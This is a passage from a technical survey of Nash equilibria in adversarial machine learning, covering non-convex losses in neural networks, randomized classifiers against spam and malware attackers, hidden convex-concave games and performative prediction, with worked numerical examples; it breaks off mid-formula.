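ReLU networks violate concavity. They divide the input space into regions, and within each region the score is a linear function of the input. The logistic loss is therefore convex in δ within each region, and concave only where it is flat. According to *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), adversarial training reduces the curvature of the loss in the input, and under a second-order approximation lower curvature goes with greater robustness. Lower curvature may make the attacker's problem easier to solve, but the loss is still not concave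 in any region where some curvature remains.

### Kinks and unbounded weights

The uniqueness theorem also requires twice-differentiable cost functions. ReLU has a kink at zero, so the pseudo-Jacobian used in the proof is undefined at some combinations of weights and inputs. This violation is the easiest to repair, because existence theorems need only continuity and a designer can replace ReLU with a smooth function. The kinks make optimization harder, because gradients can jump between nearby weights. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) derives a bound on these jumps, to which adversarial training adds a term proportional to the size of the allowed attack.

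*Piecewise Strong Convexity of Neural Networks* (Milne, 2018) proves that the loss of a ReLU network with weight decay is piecewise strongly convex on an open set that, under some conditions, contains all global minimizers. Any local minimum in this set is isolated. But a function made of strongly convex pieces can still have many minima, so the result does not establish that the loss is convex or that the learner has a unique best reply.

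Ordinary training breaks the compactness assumption because it puts no limit on the weights. In the one-unit example without the limit of 2, increasing v always lowers the loss, which approaches 0 but never reaches it, so the learner has no best reply. Limiting the weights solves this, but the equilibrium then depends on the limit. For example, if the range runs from −3 to 3, the best replies move to (3, 3) and (−3, −3).

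Weights can also diverge when the target is an ordinary bounded function. The two-unit network n · tanh(x + 1/n) − n · tanh(x) approaches the derivative of tanh as n grows, but no two-unit network equals that derivative. Petersen and colleagues showed that whenever a target has no best approximation among networks of a fixed size, the weights must grow without bound as the fit approaches the best possible. If the weights stay bounded, the limit of a sequence of networks is another network of the same size.

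ReLU networks with one hidden layer avoid some of these problems, and Petersen and colleagues conjectured that deeper ones would too. Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, disproved the conjecture for networks with hidden layers of 4 and 6 units. They constructed a function that such networks can approximate arbitrarily well in both values and slopes but can't represent exactly, and the weights diverge along every sequence of networks that approaches it. Their result concerns fitting a function over a whole region, so it doesn't show that weights must diverge on a finite training sample.

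### Features that the learner chooses

In the convex prediction game, the feature map is fixed and the attacker moves points within a convex set of feature vectors. A network's last layer is also a linear filter, but the earlier layers compute its features, and the attacker can change only the network's input.

Suppose the earlier layers turn an input x between 0 and 1 into the features (tanh(x), tanh(3x)). The endpoints give (0, 0) and about (0.76, 1.00), whose midpoint is (0.38, 0.50). No input produces that midpoint, because an input whose first feature is 0.38 has a second feature of about 0.83. The attacker can reach only points on a curve in feature space, and the curve changes whenever the learner retrains the earlier layers, whereas in a standard game one player's choice doesn't change the other's available actions.

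One could describe the attacker's actions as changes to the input. For images with a limit on how much each pixel can change, this gives a fixed convex action set, but it makes the costs non-convex. Alternatively, one could enlarge the attacker's set of feature vectors until it is convex, but this gives the attacker moves that no real input can produce. Brückner and colleagues consider such an enlargement for discrete features, and expect it to make the learner more defensive than is optimal but less defensive than a worst-case strategy would. Their theory assumes fixed features, so it offers no guarantee when the learner changes them.

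### Regularizing until the costs are convex

One repair is to strengthen the penalties until every cost is convex. In the one-unit example with x = 1, this means adding ½ρ(u² + v²) to the learner's loss. The table shows the best weights and the logistic loss, excluding the penalty, for several values of ρ.

| Penalty strength ρ | Best weights (u, v) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) or (−2, −2) | 0.14 |
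| 0.1 | (1.14, 1.67) or (−1.14, −1.67) | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | (0.66, 0.76) or (−0.66, −0.76) | 0.50 |
| 0.5 or more | (0, 0) | 0.69 |

At ρ = 0.5 the network's output no longer depends on its input, yet the cost still isn't convex over the whole range of weights. No other ρ solves the problem, because any penalty strong enough to make the cost convex also makes the zero network a best reply. The cost is the same at (u, v) and (−u, −v), and a convex cost can't be higher at their midpoint, (0, 0), than at those two points.

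*Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2023) proves a related result for loss functions with mirror symmetries and bounded negative curvature. Above some level of weight decay, every minimum lies on the mirror, where the two symmetric copies coincide. A tanh unit then has zero weights, and two interchangeable units have identical weights. In practice, accuracy drops well before weight decay reaches that level. *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty* (2020) reports that raising weight decay above 0.001, ten times a common setting, improves the predicted probabilities but lowers accuracy.

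Penalizing the attacker also has a drawback, because it weakens the attack the learner prepares for. Against the weights (2, 2), the loss has a curvature in δ of up to 0.54 within the allowed range, so a penalty of ½σδ² needs σ ≥ 0.54 to make the attacker's objective concave. At σ = 0.54, the best attack lowers x by 0.1 instead of 0.3 and raises the loss by 0.004 instead of 0.021, about a fifth as much. Some other weights in the learner's range require a larger σ.

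### Certifying an equilibrium without convexity

For some non-convex games, one can find a candidate equilibrium and then prove that it is one. In *Global Nash Equilibrium in Non-convex Multi-player Game*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) study games in which each player's cost has the form Ψ(Λ(x)), where x is the vector of all players' actions. Ψ is convex, and the components of Λ are quadratic in the player's own action, with constant second derivatives. The action sets must be compact and convex. They call an ordinary Nash equilibrium "global" to distinguish it from one that rules out gains only from small deviations.

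Their method gives each player an auxiliary variable s, which stands for the slope of Ψ, and replaces the cost with

Γ(x, s) = sᵀΛ(x) − Ψ\*(s),

where Ψ\* is the convex conjugate of Ψ. For a fixed x, the maximum of Γ over s is the original cost. For a fixed s, Γ is quadratic in the player's own action, so one can calculate which values of s make it strongly convex. The algorithm restricts s to those values and solves the resulting problem for all players together. It then checks whether each s equals the actual slope of Ψ at the solution. If so, the solution is a Nash equilibrium.

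They tested this on a small version of adversarial training with a two-layer network, in which the learner and the attacker each chose a single number. The game had a Nash equilibrium at (1.63, 0.86) and another stationary point at (−1.69, 1.90), where neither player could improve by following its gradient. Starting from (−4, −4) or (0, −3), gradient descent and two other, more elaborate gradient methods all stopped at the stationary point. The new algorithm reached the equilibrium from all six starting points shown, including two near the stationary point.

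The certificate isn't always available. Chen and colleagues note that there may be no value of s that makes Γ strongly convex, in which case the method can't start. The final check can also fail, but a failed check doesn't prove that no equilibrium exists.

Weight symmetry is another obstacle to using the method on larger networks. If the certificate succeeds, strong convexity implies that each player's equilibrium action is its only best reply to the others. But when two interchangeable hidden units in a network have different weights, swapping them gives another equally good reply, so the method can't certify such an equilibrium. This problem didn't arise in the experiment because the learner chose a single number and had no units to swap.

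*Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) rewrites adversarial training as a convex problem. It fixes a list of patterns, each specifying which training examples activate a ReLU unit, and assigns separate weight vectors to each pattern. Extra constraints prevent any allowed attack from changing a pattern, so the output stays linear in the attack and the worst attack has an explicit formula. The solution is a best commitment for the learner, but only among networks that satisfy these constraints.

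## Equilibria in randomized strategies

The spam filter with two hidden units has no equilibrium if each side must commit to a single action, but it has one if both sides may randomize. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and finitely many actions has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Irving Glicksberg extended the result in 1952 to games with infinitely many actions, provided every action set is compact and every cost function is continuous. Neither theorem requires convex cost functions or convex action sets.

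### Why randomizing restores convexity

As in von Neumann's theorem, randomizing makes expected costs linear in the probabilities. If the learner plays the weights θ₁ with probability p and θ₂ with probability 1 − p, its expected cost against an attack δ is p · c(θ₁, δ) + (1 − p) · c(θ₂, δ), regardless of how the cost c behaves between θ₁ and θ₂. The set of probability distributions is also convex, because a mixture of two distributions is another distribution.

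The network with one hidden unit had two isolated best replies, (2, 2) and (−2, −2), so the fixed-point argument for the existence of an equilibrium did not apply. If the learner can randomize, choosing between the two with any probabilities is also a best reply. The set of best replies is then convex, and the argument applies.

Prediction games with neural networks satisfy Glicksberg's conditions if the activation functions and the loss are continuous and the weights and the attacker's changes are bounded. On a computer, each weight takes finitely many values, so Nash's theorem also applies, although a network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings.

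Neither theorem describes the equilibrium. In the two-unit filter game, an equilibrium must put some probability on messages other than the endpoints 0 and 4. If the spammer tossed a coin between the endpoints, as in the guessing game, the learner would centre its filter near one end or the other, and a message at x = 2 would get past both versions.

### Randomizing within a chosen family

A distribution over all possible weights is too large to compute with directly. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) therefore restricts each player to a family of distributions. It builds on the convex prediction game of Brückner and colleagues. In its main example, each player picks the means and standard deviations of Gaussians, from which the learner draws its weights and the attacker draws its altered emails.

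This restriction loses some of the convexity that randomizing restored. A mixture of two Gaussians generally isn't a Gaussian, and the expected cost isn't linear in the means and standard deviations. The existence theorem therefore needs compact convex parameter sets and continuous expected costs that are quasi-convex in each player's own parameters. A cost is quasi-convex if the parameters that keep it below any given level form a convex set. A linear support vector machine (SVM) satisfies these conditions. Many nonlinear models don't if the attacker changes the raw input, and neural networks have the same problem.

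For uniqueness, Rota Bulò and colleagues again use Rosen's condition, assuming strongly convex expected penalties and smooth, convex expected losses. Let A be the minimum curvature that the learner's penalty and expected loss together guarantee in its own parameters, and let B be the same quantity for the attacker. The equilibrium is unique if A · B > τ, where τ is the largest squared norm of the average of the two losses' cross-derivatives. These derivatives measure how each player's marginal loss changes with the other's parameters. Unlike the 2012 theorem, this one doesn't require equal curvature, but its τ includes the curvature of the losses and can be much larger.

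The uniqueness result doesn't cover their own SVM because the SVM doesn't penalize the intercept. Penalizing or dropping the intercept would fix this if the penalties were strong enough. They did neither, arguing that the extra regularization would weaken either the learner or the simulated attacker and could produce a worse filter.

They tested the randomized SVM on spam with 1,000 word features and on malicious PDF files with 114 keyword features, measuring the share of attacks caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%. As the attacker changed more features, the randomized SVM held up better than an ordinary SVM and the SVM from the original prediction game. So did InvarSVM, an earlier worst-case method that doesn't randomize. On spam, these two methods spread their weights more evenly over the features, which forces an attacker to change more words. It isn't clear that randomizing itself helped,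 and the paper doesn't resolve this.

### The attacker as a distribution near the data

Glicksberg's theorem doesn't cover classification error, which jumps between 0 and 1 at the decision boundary, or networks with unbounded weights. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves a result that covers both. The attacker turns the data distribution P into a new distribution Q by moving each example by at most ε without changing its label, and may split an example's probability among several new positions. The learner chooses a distribution μ over network parameters, and its expected loss is linear in each of Q and μ.

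The theorem requires a bounded, non-negative loss that takes the higher value wherever it jumps as the input changes. Classification error qualifies for networks with continuous activations if a score of exactly zero counts as a mistake. Then

inf over μ of max over Q of E[loss] = max over Q of inf over μ of E[loss].

The learner's side has an "inf" rather than a "min" because the learner may be able to approach the best value without reaching it. The proof uses a minimax theorem by Ky Fan that requires compactness for only one player. The attacker's set of distributions is convex and compact, so the learner's weights can be unbounded.

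The attacker always has an optimal distribution. If the learner has one too, the two form an exact Nash equilibrium. Otherwise the game has only approximate equilibria, in which the learner comes within any chosen δ > 0 of the best value. The table shows how the theorem's conditions apply to the usual cases.

| Learner's options | Loss | Guaranteed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many classifiers | Any loss the theorem covers | Exact |
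| Compact set of weights | Continuous, such as cross-entropy on bounded inputs | Exact |
| Compact set of weights | Classification error | Approximate |
| Unlimited weights | Classification error or another bounded loss | Approximate |

Because the equation holds, a learner could publish its probabilities without doing any worse, as long as each draw stays secret. An attacker may need to randomize only if it has to move without knowing those probabilities. If it knows them, some single change to each example is a best reply.

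Meunier and colleagues illustrate this with points on a line. Half of the examples have label −1 and sit at x = 0. The rest have label +1 and sit at −1 or 1 with equal probability. The attacker can move any example by up to 1. The learner has two classifiers, f₁ and f₂. The first predicts +1 only below −½, and the second predicts +1 only above ½. Each misclassifies a quarter of the examples when the data is unchanged and all of them under attack.

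If the learner tosses a fair coin between f₁ and f₂, the attacker can still get every positive example misclassified by moving it to 0, where both classifiers predict −1. It can move a negative example to −1, which fools only f₁, or to 1, which fools only f₂. Half of the attacks on negative examples therefore fail, and the error falls from 1 to ¾. If the attacker always moved the negative examples to 1, the learner could switch to f₁ and cut the error to ½. The attacker therefore tosses a fair coin as well, and neither side can improve.

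This equilibrium exists only because the learner is limited to f₁ and f₂. The deterministic classifier that always predicts −1 has an error of ½ under every attack, which is lower than the mixture's error.

### Finding a good mixture

With a fixed list of L classifiers, the learner only has to choose L probabilities, and its worst-case loss is convex in them. Meunier and colleagues' basic algorithm repeats three steps:

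1. Find the best attack on the current mixture.
2. Measure each classifier's loss on the attacked data.
3. Shift probability away from the classifiers with high loss, and project back to valid probabilities.

After T steps, the best mixture found is within 2δ + 2M√(L/T) of the optimum on the training sample, where L is the number of classifiers, M is the largest possible loss, and δ is the error in computing the attack. With four classifiers, classification error as the loss and a perfect attack, 10,000 steps guarantee a mixture within 4 percentage points of the optimum.

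Finding the best attack on a mixture of classifiers is NP-hard in general, even when the classifiers are linear, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) studies an attacker who tries to minimize the accuracy of the best classifier in a set. It gives a convex relaxation that, under certain conditions, gets arbitrarily close to an optimal attack in polynomial time.

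Meunier and colleagues also tried replacing the worst attack with a smooth average over sampled attacks, weighted heavily towards the most damaging ones. A parameter α controls the smoothing, and letting α go to 0 recovers the true maximum. Their bound on the sampling error contains the factor e^(M/α), where M is an upper bound on the loss. Their image experiments used α = 0.001, which makes this factor e^1000 even when the loss never exceeds 1, so the bound is too large to be informative for those experiments.

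For neural networks they also had to train the classifiers, which they did with a heuristic that attacks the current mixture, updates one randomly chosen network on the attacked images, and occasionally adjusts the probabilities. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, mixtures of ResNet18 networks beat a single adversarially trained network by a little over one percentage point under attack. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. The comparison used the better of two runs for each set-up, so a gain this small is weak evidence that mixtures help.

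### An attacker who avoids needless changes

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied an attacker who is penalized for the changes it makes. Without such a penalty, a trivial pure-strategy equilibrium can exist. For example, if the two classes form overlapping bell curves on a line, the attacker can push every example towards the boundary, including examples too far away to cross it. The best boundary then stays where it was, and neither side can gain by changing its strategy.

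They then penalized the attacker by λ times either the share of examples it moves or the average distance it moves them, with λ between 0 and 1. The learner may use any classifier with a continuous score, and examples of both classes can occur anywhere. Under either penalty, the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium.

The reason is easiest to see when the attacker incurs a penalty λ for each example it moves. It gains 1 when a correctly classified example crosses the boundary, so it moves every such example that can cross and leaves the others alone. This removes the positive examples from the strip just inside the positive side. The negative examples there remain, so the learner would do better to relabel the strip as negative. The old attack is then no longer the attacker's best reply. A strong penalty on the attacker could guarantee a unique equilibrium in the convex game, but here the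 penalty rules out a pure equilibrium because the loss is a step function and the learner can redraw its boundary freely.

A game can lack a pure equilibrium even when the learner gains nothing by randomizing. In the guessing game, for example, the learner's best play is ½ whether or not it may randomize. Pinot and colleagues therefore proved separately that a mixture of two classifiers beats any single classifier h₁ against the penalized attacker. The learner plays h₁ with probability α and otherwise plays h₂, its best reply to the optimal attack on h₁. When the penalty is λ for each example moved, α must exceed both λ and 1 − λ. An attack that fools only h₂ then succeeds with probability 1 − α, which is too low to justify the penalty.

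The guaranteed improvement is small when the penalty is small. The attacker can ignore h₂ and reuse its attack on h₁, which keeps at least a fraction α of its earlier success rate. The learner therefore gains at most 1 − α, which is less than λ. With λ = 0.05, the improvement is below 5 percentage points.

In the experiments, one network was trained adversarially and a second was trained normally on attacks against the first. The mixture chose between them at random, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. But an attacker could target only the first network. If that network is as robust as the single network trained the same way, its accuracy falls to 0.42, and the mixture's accuracy is at most 0.8 · 0.42 + 0.2 ≈ 0.54, even if the second network never errs. The reported accuracy is above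 this bound, so the test probably did not use the strongest available attack.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, note that randomized ensembles built with existing methods had turned out to be more vulnerable than first claimed. They also prove that a randomized ensemble is never less robust than its worst member. Using two linear classifiers, they show that a deterministic ensemble that averages its members' outputs can be less robust than its worst member.

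### When a mixture beats every single classifier

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out exactly how much randomizing gains against an attacker who pays no penalty. For each example, they take the total probability of the classifiers that the attacker could fool one at a time, and subtract the largest probability that it can fool with a single change. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which one player hides a coin's face and the other guesses it. Averaged over the data,

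robust error of the mixture = average robust error of its members − average matching penny gap.

A mixture therefore beats the best available classifier exactly when the average gap is larger than the members' average shortfall from the best. In the example with f₁ and f₂, the negative examples have a gap of ½ and make up half of the data, so the error falls by ¼, from 1 to ¾. In another example from the paper, no linear classifier has a robust error below ⅓, but an even mixture of two achieves ¼.

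With two classes, however, some deterministic classifier always has robust error at least as low as the mixture's. Let p(x) be the probability that a randomized filter blocks message x. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, define a deterministic filter that blocks x when p(x) > t. If a spammer can lower p(x) to 0.7 but no further, the message gets past the randomized filter 30% of the time and past the 30% of deterministic filters with thresholds of 0.7 or more. The same holds for legitimate mail, so the randomized filter's robust error is the average of the deterministic filters' robust errors, and at least one of those filters does no worse than the average.

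In the example with f₁ and f₂, a high threshold gives the rule "predict +1 only if both classifiers do". The two never both predict +1, so this rule always predicts −1 and has an error of ½. In the linear example, the two possible rules are "predict +1 if either classifier does" and "predict +1 only if both do", and their errors average ¼. Every deterministic classifier's error in that example is a multiple of ⅙, so one of the two rules has an error of at most ⅙. This is lower than the best mixture's error, although the rule isn't linear.

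Randomizing thus compensates for a limited choice of classifiers. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that randomizing doesn't help if the learner can use the union and the intersection of any two of its decision regions. Linear classifiers don't have this property, and networks of a fixed size may not either, since combining two of them can require a larger network. The learner also doesn't need to randomize when the classes are more than 2ε apart, because a nearest-neighbour rule then makes no errors under attack, as Meunier and colleagues proved.

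This is consistent with the result of Pinot and colleagues, whose attacker incurs a penalty. Suppose the penalty for moving a message is λ. Against the randomized filter above, the spammer nets 0.3 − λ. Against the deterministic filters, it attacks only when it will succeed, so it nets 0.3 · (1 − λ) on average, which is more. The deterministic filters can therefore do worse on average than the randomized filter, so randomizing can help.

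With three or more classes, randomizing can help even a learner who can use any classifier. Put three equally likely examples with different labels at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 2ε. The attacker can move any two of them to the midpoint between them, but no point is within reach of all three. A deterministic classifier must give each midpoint one label, so it can protect only one example and has a robust error of ⅔. A classifier that chooses at random between the two relevant labels at each midpoint has a robust error of ½. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) constructed several discrete distributions where the gain is significant and identified three structural conditions that the data must satisfy for randomizing to help.

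### An attacker who can try again

A detector can randomize by drawing a new model for each file or by varying its alarm threshold. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) studies a game in which the optimal defence is to choose randomly among threshold classifiers. Whether randomizing helps in practice depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and what counts as success.

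The robust error of a mixture is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues let the attacker query the classifier as often as it likes while preparing, but don't let it see or influence the final draw. This measure suits bulk spam, where the spammer cares about the share of messages that arrive, but a malware author may need only one copy to get through. If the classifier is redrawn for each attempt and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

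An attacker might be able to edit 20% of malicious files to evade a deterministic detector, but could edit every malicious file to evade a randomized detector with probability 15%.

| Attempts per file | Files that evade the deterministic detector | Files that evade the randomized detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% |
| 2 | 20% | 28% |
| 10 | 20% | 80% |
| 20 | 20% | 96% |

The randomized detector is better against one attempt and worse against two or more. The same happens in the triangle example, where a second attempt raises the attacker's chance of success from ½ to ¾, above the ⅔ chance against the best deterministic classifier.

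Drawing one model at installation and keeping it secret prevents these repeated draws, but an attacker who can test files against the installed copy may work out which model it is. If so, the matching penny gap disappears and the expected error rises to the average of the members' errors, from ¼ back to ⅓ in the linear example. Random answers don't prevent such probing either. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts an attack that uses only predicted labels for use against classifiers with random outputs.

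The designer could also let the file's contents determine the draw, so that resubmitting the same file gives the same answer, but the attacker could still get a new draw by changing an irrelevant byte. For classifiers that add random noise to their input, *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general way to remove the randomness while retaining performance. An attacker then gains nothing by resubmitting an identical file, though it can still search for a different edit that works.

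## Games that are convex in what the networks compute

Randomizing restores convexity, but it replaces one network with a distribution over networks. Some games are already convex in the networks' outputs, but not in their weights. In the one-unit example, averaging the weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2) raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.69. Averaging the two networks' outputs can't raise it above 0.14, because the logistic loss is convex in the output.

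A game has hidden convexity if its cost has the form L(F_θ, G_w), where L is convex in F and concave in G. F_θ is what the learner's network computes with weights θ, and G_w is what the attacker's network computes with weights w. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Flokas and Piliouras, 2021) calls these hidden convex-concave games. If L were continuous and the functions available to each player formed a compact convex set, the minimax theorem would give an equilibrium in F and G. Any weights that compute those two functions would then be a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. But the functions that networks of a fixed size can compute generally don't form a convex set.

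### One large network in place of a mixture

Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, get around this problem by using one large network in place of many small ones. In their games, a player picks either a function or a probability distribution. Averaging functions means averaging their outputs at each input, and averaging distributions means mixing them. The distinction matters in a generative adversarial network (GAN), where a generator makes fake images from random noise and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The payoff is linear in the distribution of fake images, but it generally isn't convex in the function that turns noise into images.

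The proof has three steps:

1. Let each player use any average of its small networks. The available sets are then convex, and if the original sets are compact, the game has a value.
2. Draw K networks at random from a player's optimal average and weight them equally. If the payoff is bilinear, meaning linear in each player's model when the other's is fixed, a moderate K comes within ε of the value.
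3. Merge the K networks into one. For functions, this means placing them side by side and dividing the last layer's weights by K. For distributions that a ReLU network generates from one random number between 0 and 1, the merged network cuts that interval into K pieces and runs a different generator on each.

The theorem then guarantees a pair of networks with p weights each that form an approximate equilibrium against smaller opponents. When both players pick functions, the opponents can have up to roughly

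(ε / 2D) · √(p / log(4LR√p / ε))

weights. D is the range of the payoff, L is how fast the payoff can change with the weights, and R is the largest allowed weight. With D = 1, LR = 10 and an error of ε = 0.1, networks with 100 million weights have this guarantee only against opponents with about 130 weights. Doubling the opponents' size takes slightly more than four times as many weights. If a player picks a distribution, there is a further error proportional to 1/R, because a continuous network can't jump instantly from one generator to the next.

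A full-size opponent may therefore still gain much more than ε. Gidel and colleagues also trained a single pair of networks on a version of Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide their armies among battlefields. Over 40 runs with three battlefields, the trained player approached a strategy that no opponent could exploit. These networks used 16 random inputs, whereas the theorem for distributions covers only one.

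### Gradient training with very wide networks

The minimax theorem doesn't provide a way to find the equilibrium. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove that gradient training finds one when both players use sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer and the cost has the separable form

L(F, G) = I₁(F) + Σᵢⱼ F(xᵢ)ᵀ Aᵢⱼ G(x′ⱼ) − I₃(G).

I₁ and I₃ are sums of smooth, strongly convex losses on each player's own outputs. The players affect each other only through the middle term, which is bilinear in their outputs. The inputs xᵢ and x′ⱼ and the matrices Aᵢⱼ stay fixed during training.

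The algorithm is alternating gradient descent-ascent. The learner takes a gradient step to lower the cost, and the attacker then takes a step to raise it, using the learner's new weights. Taking turns matters even in the simple game with cost θ · w, where simultaneous steps make the players spiral outward without limit, while alternating steps keep them circling at a bounded distance. In the separable game, the strongly convex terms help pull the players toward the equilibrium.

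Hidden convexity doesn't prevent gradient training from getting stuck. Suppose the learner's output is a = v · tanh(u), the attacker chooses a number b directly, and the cost is ½(a − 1)² + ab − ½b². The only equilibrium in outputs is a = b = ½. But at u = v = b = 0 every gradient is zero, so training that starts there never moves. The learner could cut its cost from ½ to 0 by choosing weights that give a = 1, but small changes in u or v don't affect the output to first order.

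To rule out such points, the proof tracks the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs on the training data with respect to its weights. As long as the Jacobian's smallest singular value stays above zero, any small change in the outputs can be produced by some small change in the weights. The game then satisfies a two-sided Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which means that the squared norm of each player's gradient is at least a fixed multiple of what that player could gain by switching to its best reply. If both gradients are zero, neither player can gain by switching, so the point is a Nash equilibrium and also a global minimax point.

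The remaining task is to show that training never reaches weights where the Jacobian degenerates. With random Gaussian starting weights and enough hidden units, the smallest singular value starts at some σ₀ > 0 with high probability. If β limits how fast the Jacobian changes with the weights, the singular value stays above σ₀/2 within a distance of σ₀/(2β) from the start. The total distance that the weights travel is at most

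√(2α) · √P₀ / (1 − √c),

where c = 1 − μ_θμ_w² / (36ℓ³). Here μ_θ and μ_w are the players' PL constants, ℓ bounds how fast the gradients change, and α depends on the same constants and the step sizes. P₀ measures how far the starting point is from equilibrium. It adds the excess of the learner's worst-case cost over the equilibrium value to a multiple of what the attacker could still gain. The bound is finite because the steps shrink geometrically. With enough width it is smaller than σ₀/(2β), so the weights never leave the safe region.

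Convergence is exponential, but the guaranteed rate can be very slow. If both PL constants are a tenth of ℓ, the learner's step size is 1/1,800 of the attacker's, and the distance measure P is guaranteed to halve only about every 25,000 steps.

The required width is of order μ²n³/d hidden units, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples, d is the input dimension and μ is the strong-convexity constant of the player's own loss. Each hidden unit has d incoming weights, so the first layer needs on the order of μ²n³ weights. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, that is about 2 × 10¹⁴ weights if μ and the other constants are set to 1. If the data vary much more in some directions than in others, the required width can rise to order n⁴. The paper cites earlier work in which a width of about n^(3/2) is enough for ordinary training.

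The theorem also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and the proof excludes odd functions such as tanh. The theorem assumes that an equilibrium exists. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis defend this assumption partly by arguing that the weights stay bounded, so that classical minimax theorems apply. But bounded weights aren't enough, as the guessing game shows. A better justification is that very wide networks can produce any outputs on a finite set of distinct inputs. The separable cost has exactly one equilibrium in the outputs, so such networks can produce it.

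### Choosing inputs to fixed random networks

Their second result reverses the roles of weights and inputs. Both networks keep their random weights, and each player chooses the input to its own network. The cost is

F(θ)ᵀ A G(w) + (ε/2)‖F(θ)‖² − (ε/2)‖G(w)‖²,

where θ and w are now the inputs. The theorem states that alternating gradient steps reach an approximate equilibrium with high probability if the random weights have suitably small variances.

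The proof bounds the Jacobian's smallest singular value from below by multiplying the smallest singular values of the two layers' weight matrices, which isn't valid when the first matrix is tall and the second is wide. For example, the column (0, 1) and the row (1, 0) each have a singular value of 1, but the row times the column is 0. Large random matrices are unlikely to cancel completely, so a weaker bound may hold, but the theorem's conditions on the variances rely on the stated bound.

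In a test on rock-paper-scissors, each player controlled five input numbers, which its network turned into probabilities for the three moves. Both players converged to playing each move a third of the time. The penalties in this test pulled each player towards equal probabilities, which made the equilibrium easier to reach.

Attacking a classifier also means optimizing the input to a fixed network, but a deployed classifier has trained weights. The attacker also interacts directly with that network, whereas in this game a fixed matrix links the outputs of two separate networks.

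### Whether adversarial training qualifies

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis list adversarial training among their motivating applications and describe the generation of adversarial examples as hidden convex-concave "under appropriate conditions". But the standard adversarial training game doesn't have the separable form their theorem requires, in which each network processes its own fixed inputs. The attacker outputs a changed input, which passes through the learner's network, giving a loss of ℓ(F(x + δ), y).

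The learner's outputs on the original data don't determine this cost. In the one-unit network, the weights (2, 1) and (0.6, 1.795) both give an output of 0.96 at x = 1. If the attacker lowers x to 0.7, the outputs become 0.89 and 0.71. The cost generally isn't concave in δ either.

Alternating gradient steps in adversarial training are therefore no longer guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium. Equilibria are also no longer equivalent to points where both gradients vanish, so training may stop at a point that is not an equilibrium, as in the example with u = v = b = 0.

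The game regains some hidden convexity if the attacker chooses a distribution over changed examples, as in the game of Meunier and colleagues. The expected loss is then linear in that distribution and, for cross-entropy, convex in the learner's function.

| Attacker chooses | Loss | Convex in the learner's function | Concave in the attacker's choice | Bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change per example | Cross-entropy | Yes | Generally not | No |
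| A distribution over changed examples | Cross-entropy | Yes | Yes | No |
| A distribution over changed examples | Linear, −y · score | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With cross-entropy, the learner can average networks instead of randomizing among them. Against any attack, averaging their scores gives a loss no higher than their average loss, and the merging step described above turns the averaged networks into a single wider one. This argument fails for classification error, which isn't convex in the scores. That is consistent with Dbouk and Shanbhag's example of an averaged ensemble that was less robust than its worst member.

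The approximate minimax theorem of Gidel and colleagues does not cover even this version, because cross-entropy is curved in the scores, so the payoff is not bilinear. They note that their sampling argument could work without bilinearity, but the bound would then depend on the complexity of the set of all averages of networks, which is hard to estimate. They also regard adversarial training as a Stackelberg problem.

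### Data that respond to the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) introduced a framework in which the data change in response to the model, whether or not anyone is trying to defeat it. A learner deploys a model, collects the resulting data, retrains on them and repeats. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining does not improve it.

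If the data's response is an attacker's best reply, a stable model and that response form a Nash equilibrium. A learner who anticipates the response would instead choose the model with the lowest loss after the data have shifted, which gives a Stackelberg equilibrium. The two models can be far apart. Suppose the learner chooses θ between −1 and 1, its loss is ½θ² − zθ, and the data respond with z = 0.75θ. Each retraining sets θ to the current z, so θ shrinks by a quarter each time and approaches 0. With the response included, the loss is −¼θ², which is highest at 0, so the stable model is the worst choice. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the gap between a unique stable model and the best one can be arbitrarily large, even when the loss is strongly convex.

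The original convergence proof for repeated retraining required a loss that is strongly convex in the weights, which excludes neural networks. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, require strong convexity only in the predictions and assume that the data respond to the predictions. Under their conditions, each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models' predictions by at most

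√(Cε) · M / γ.

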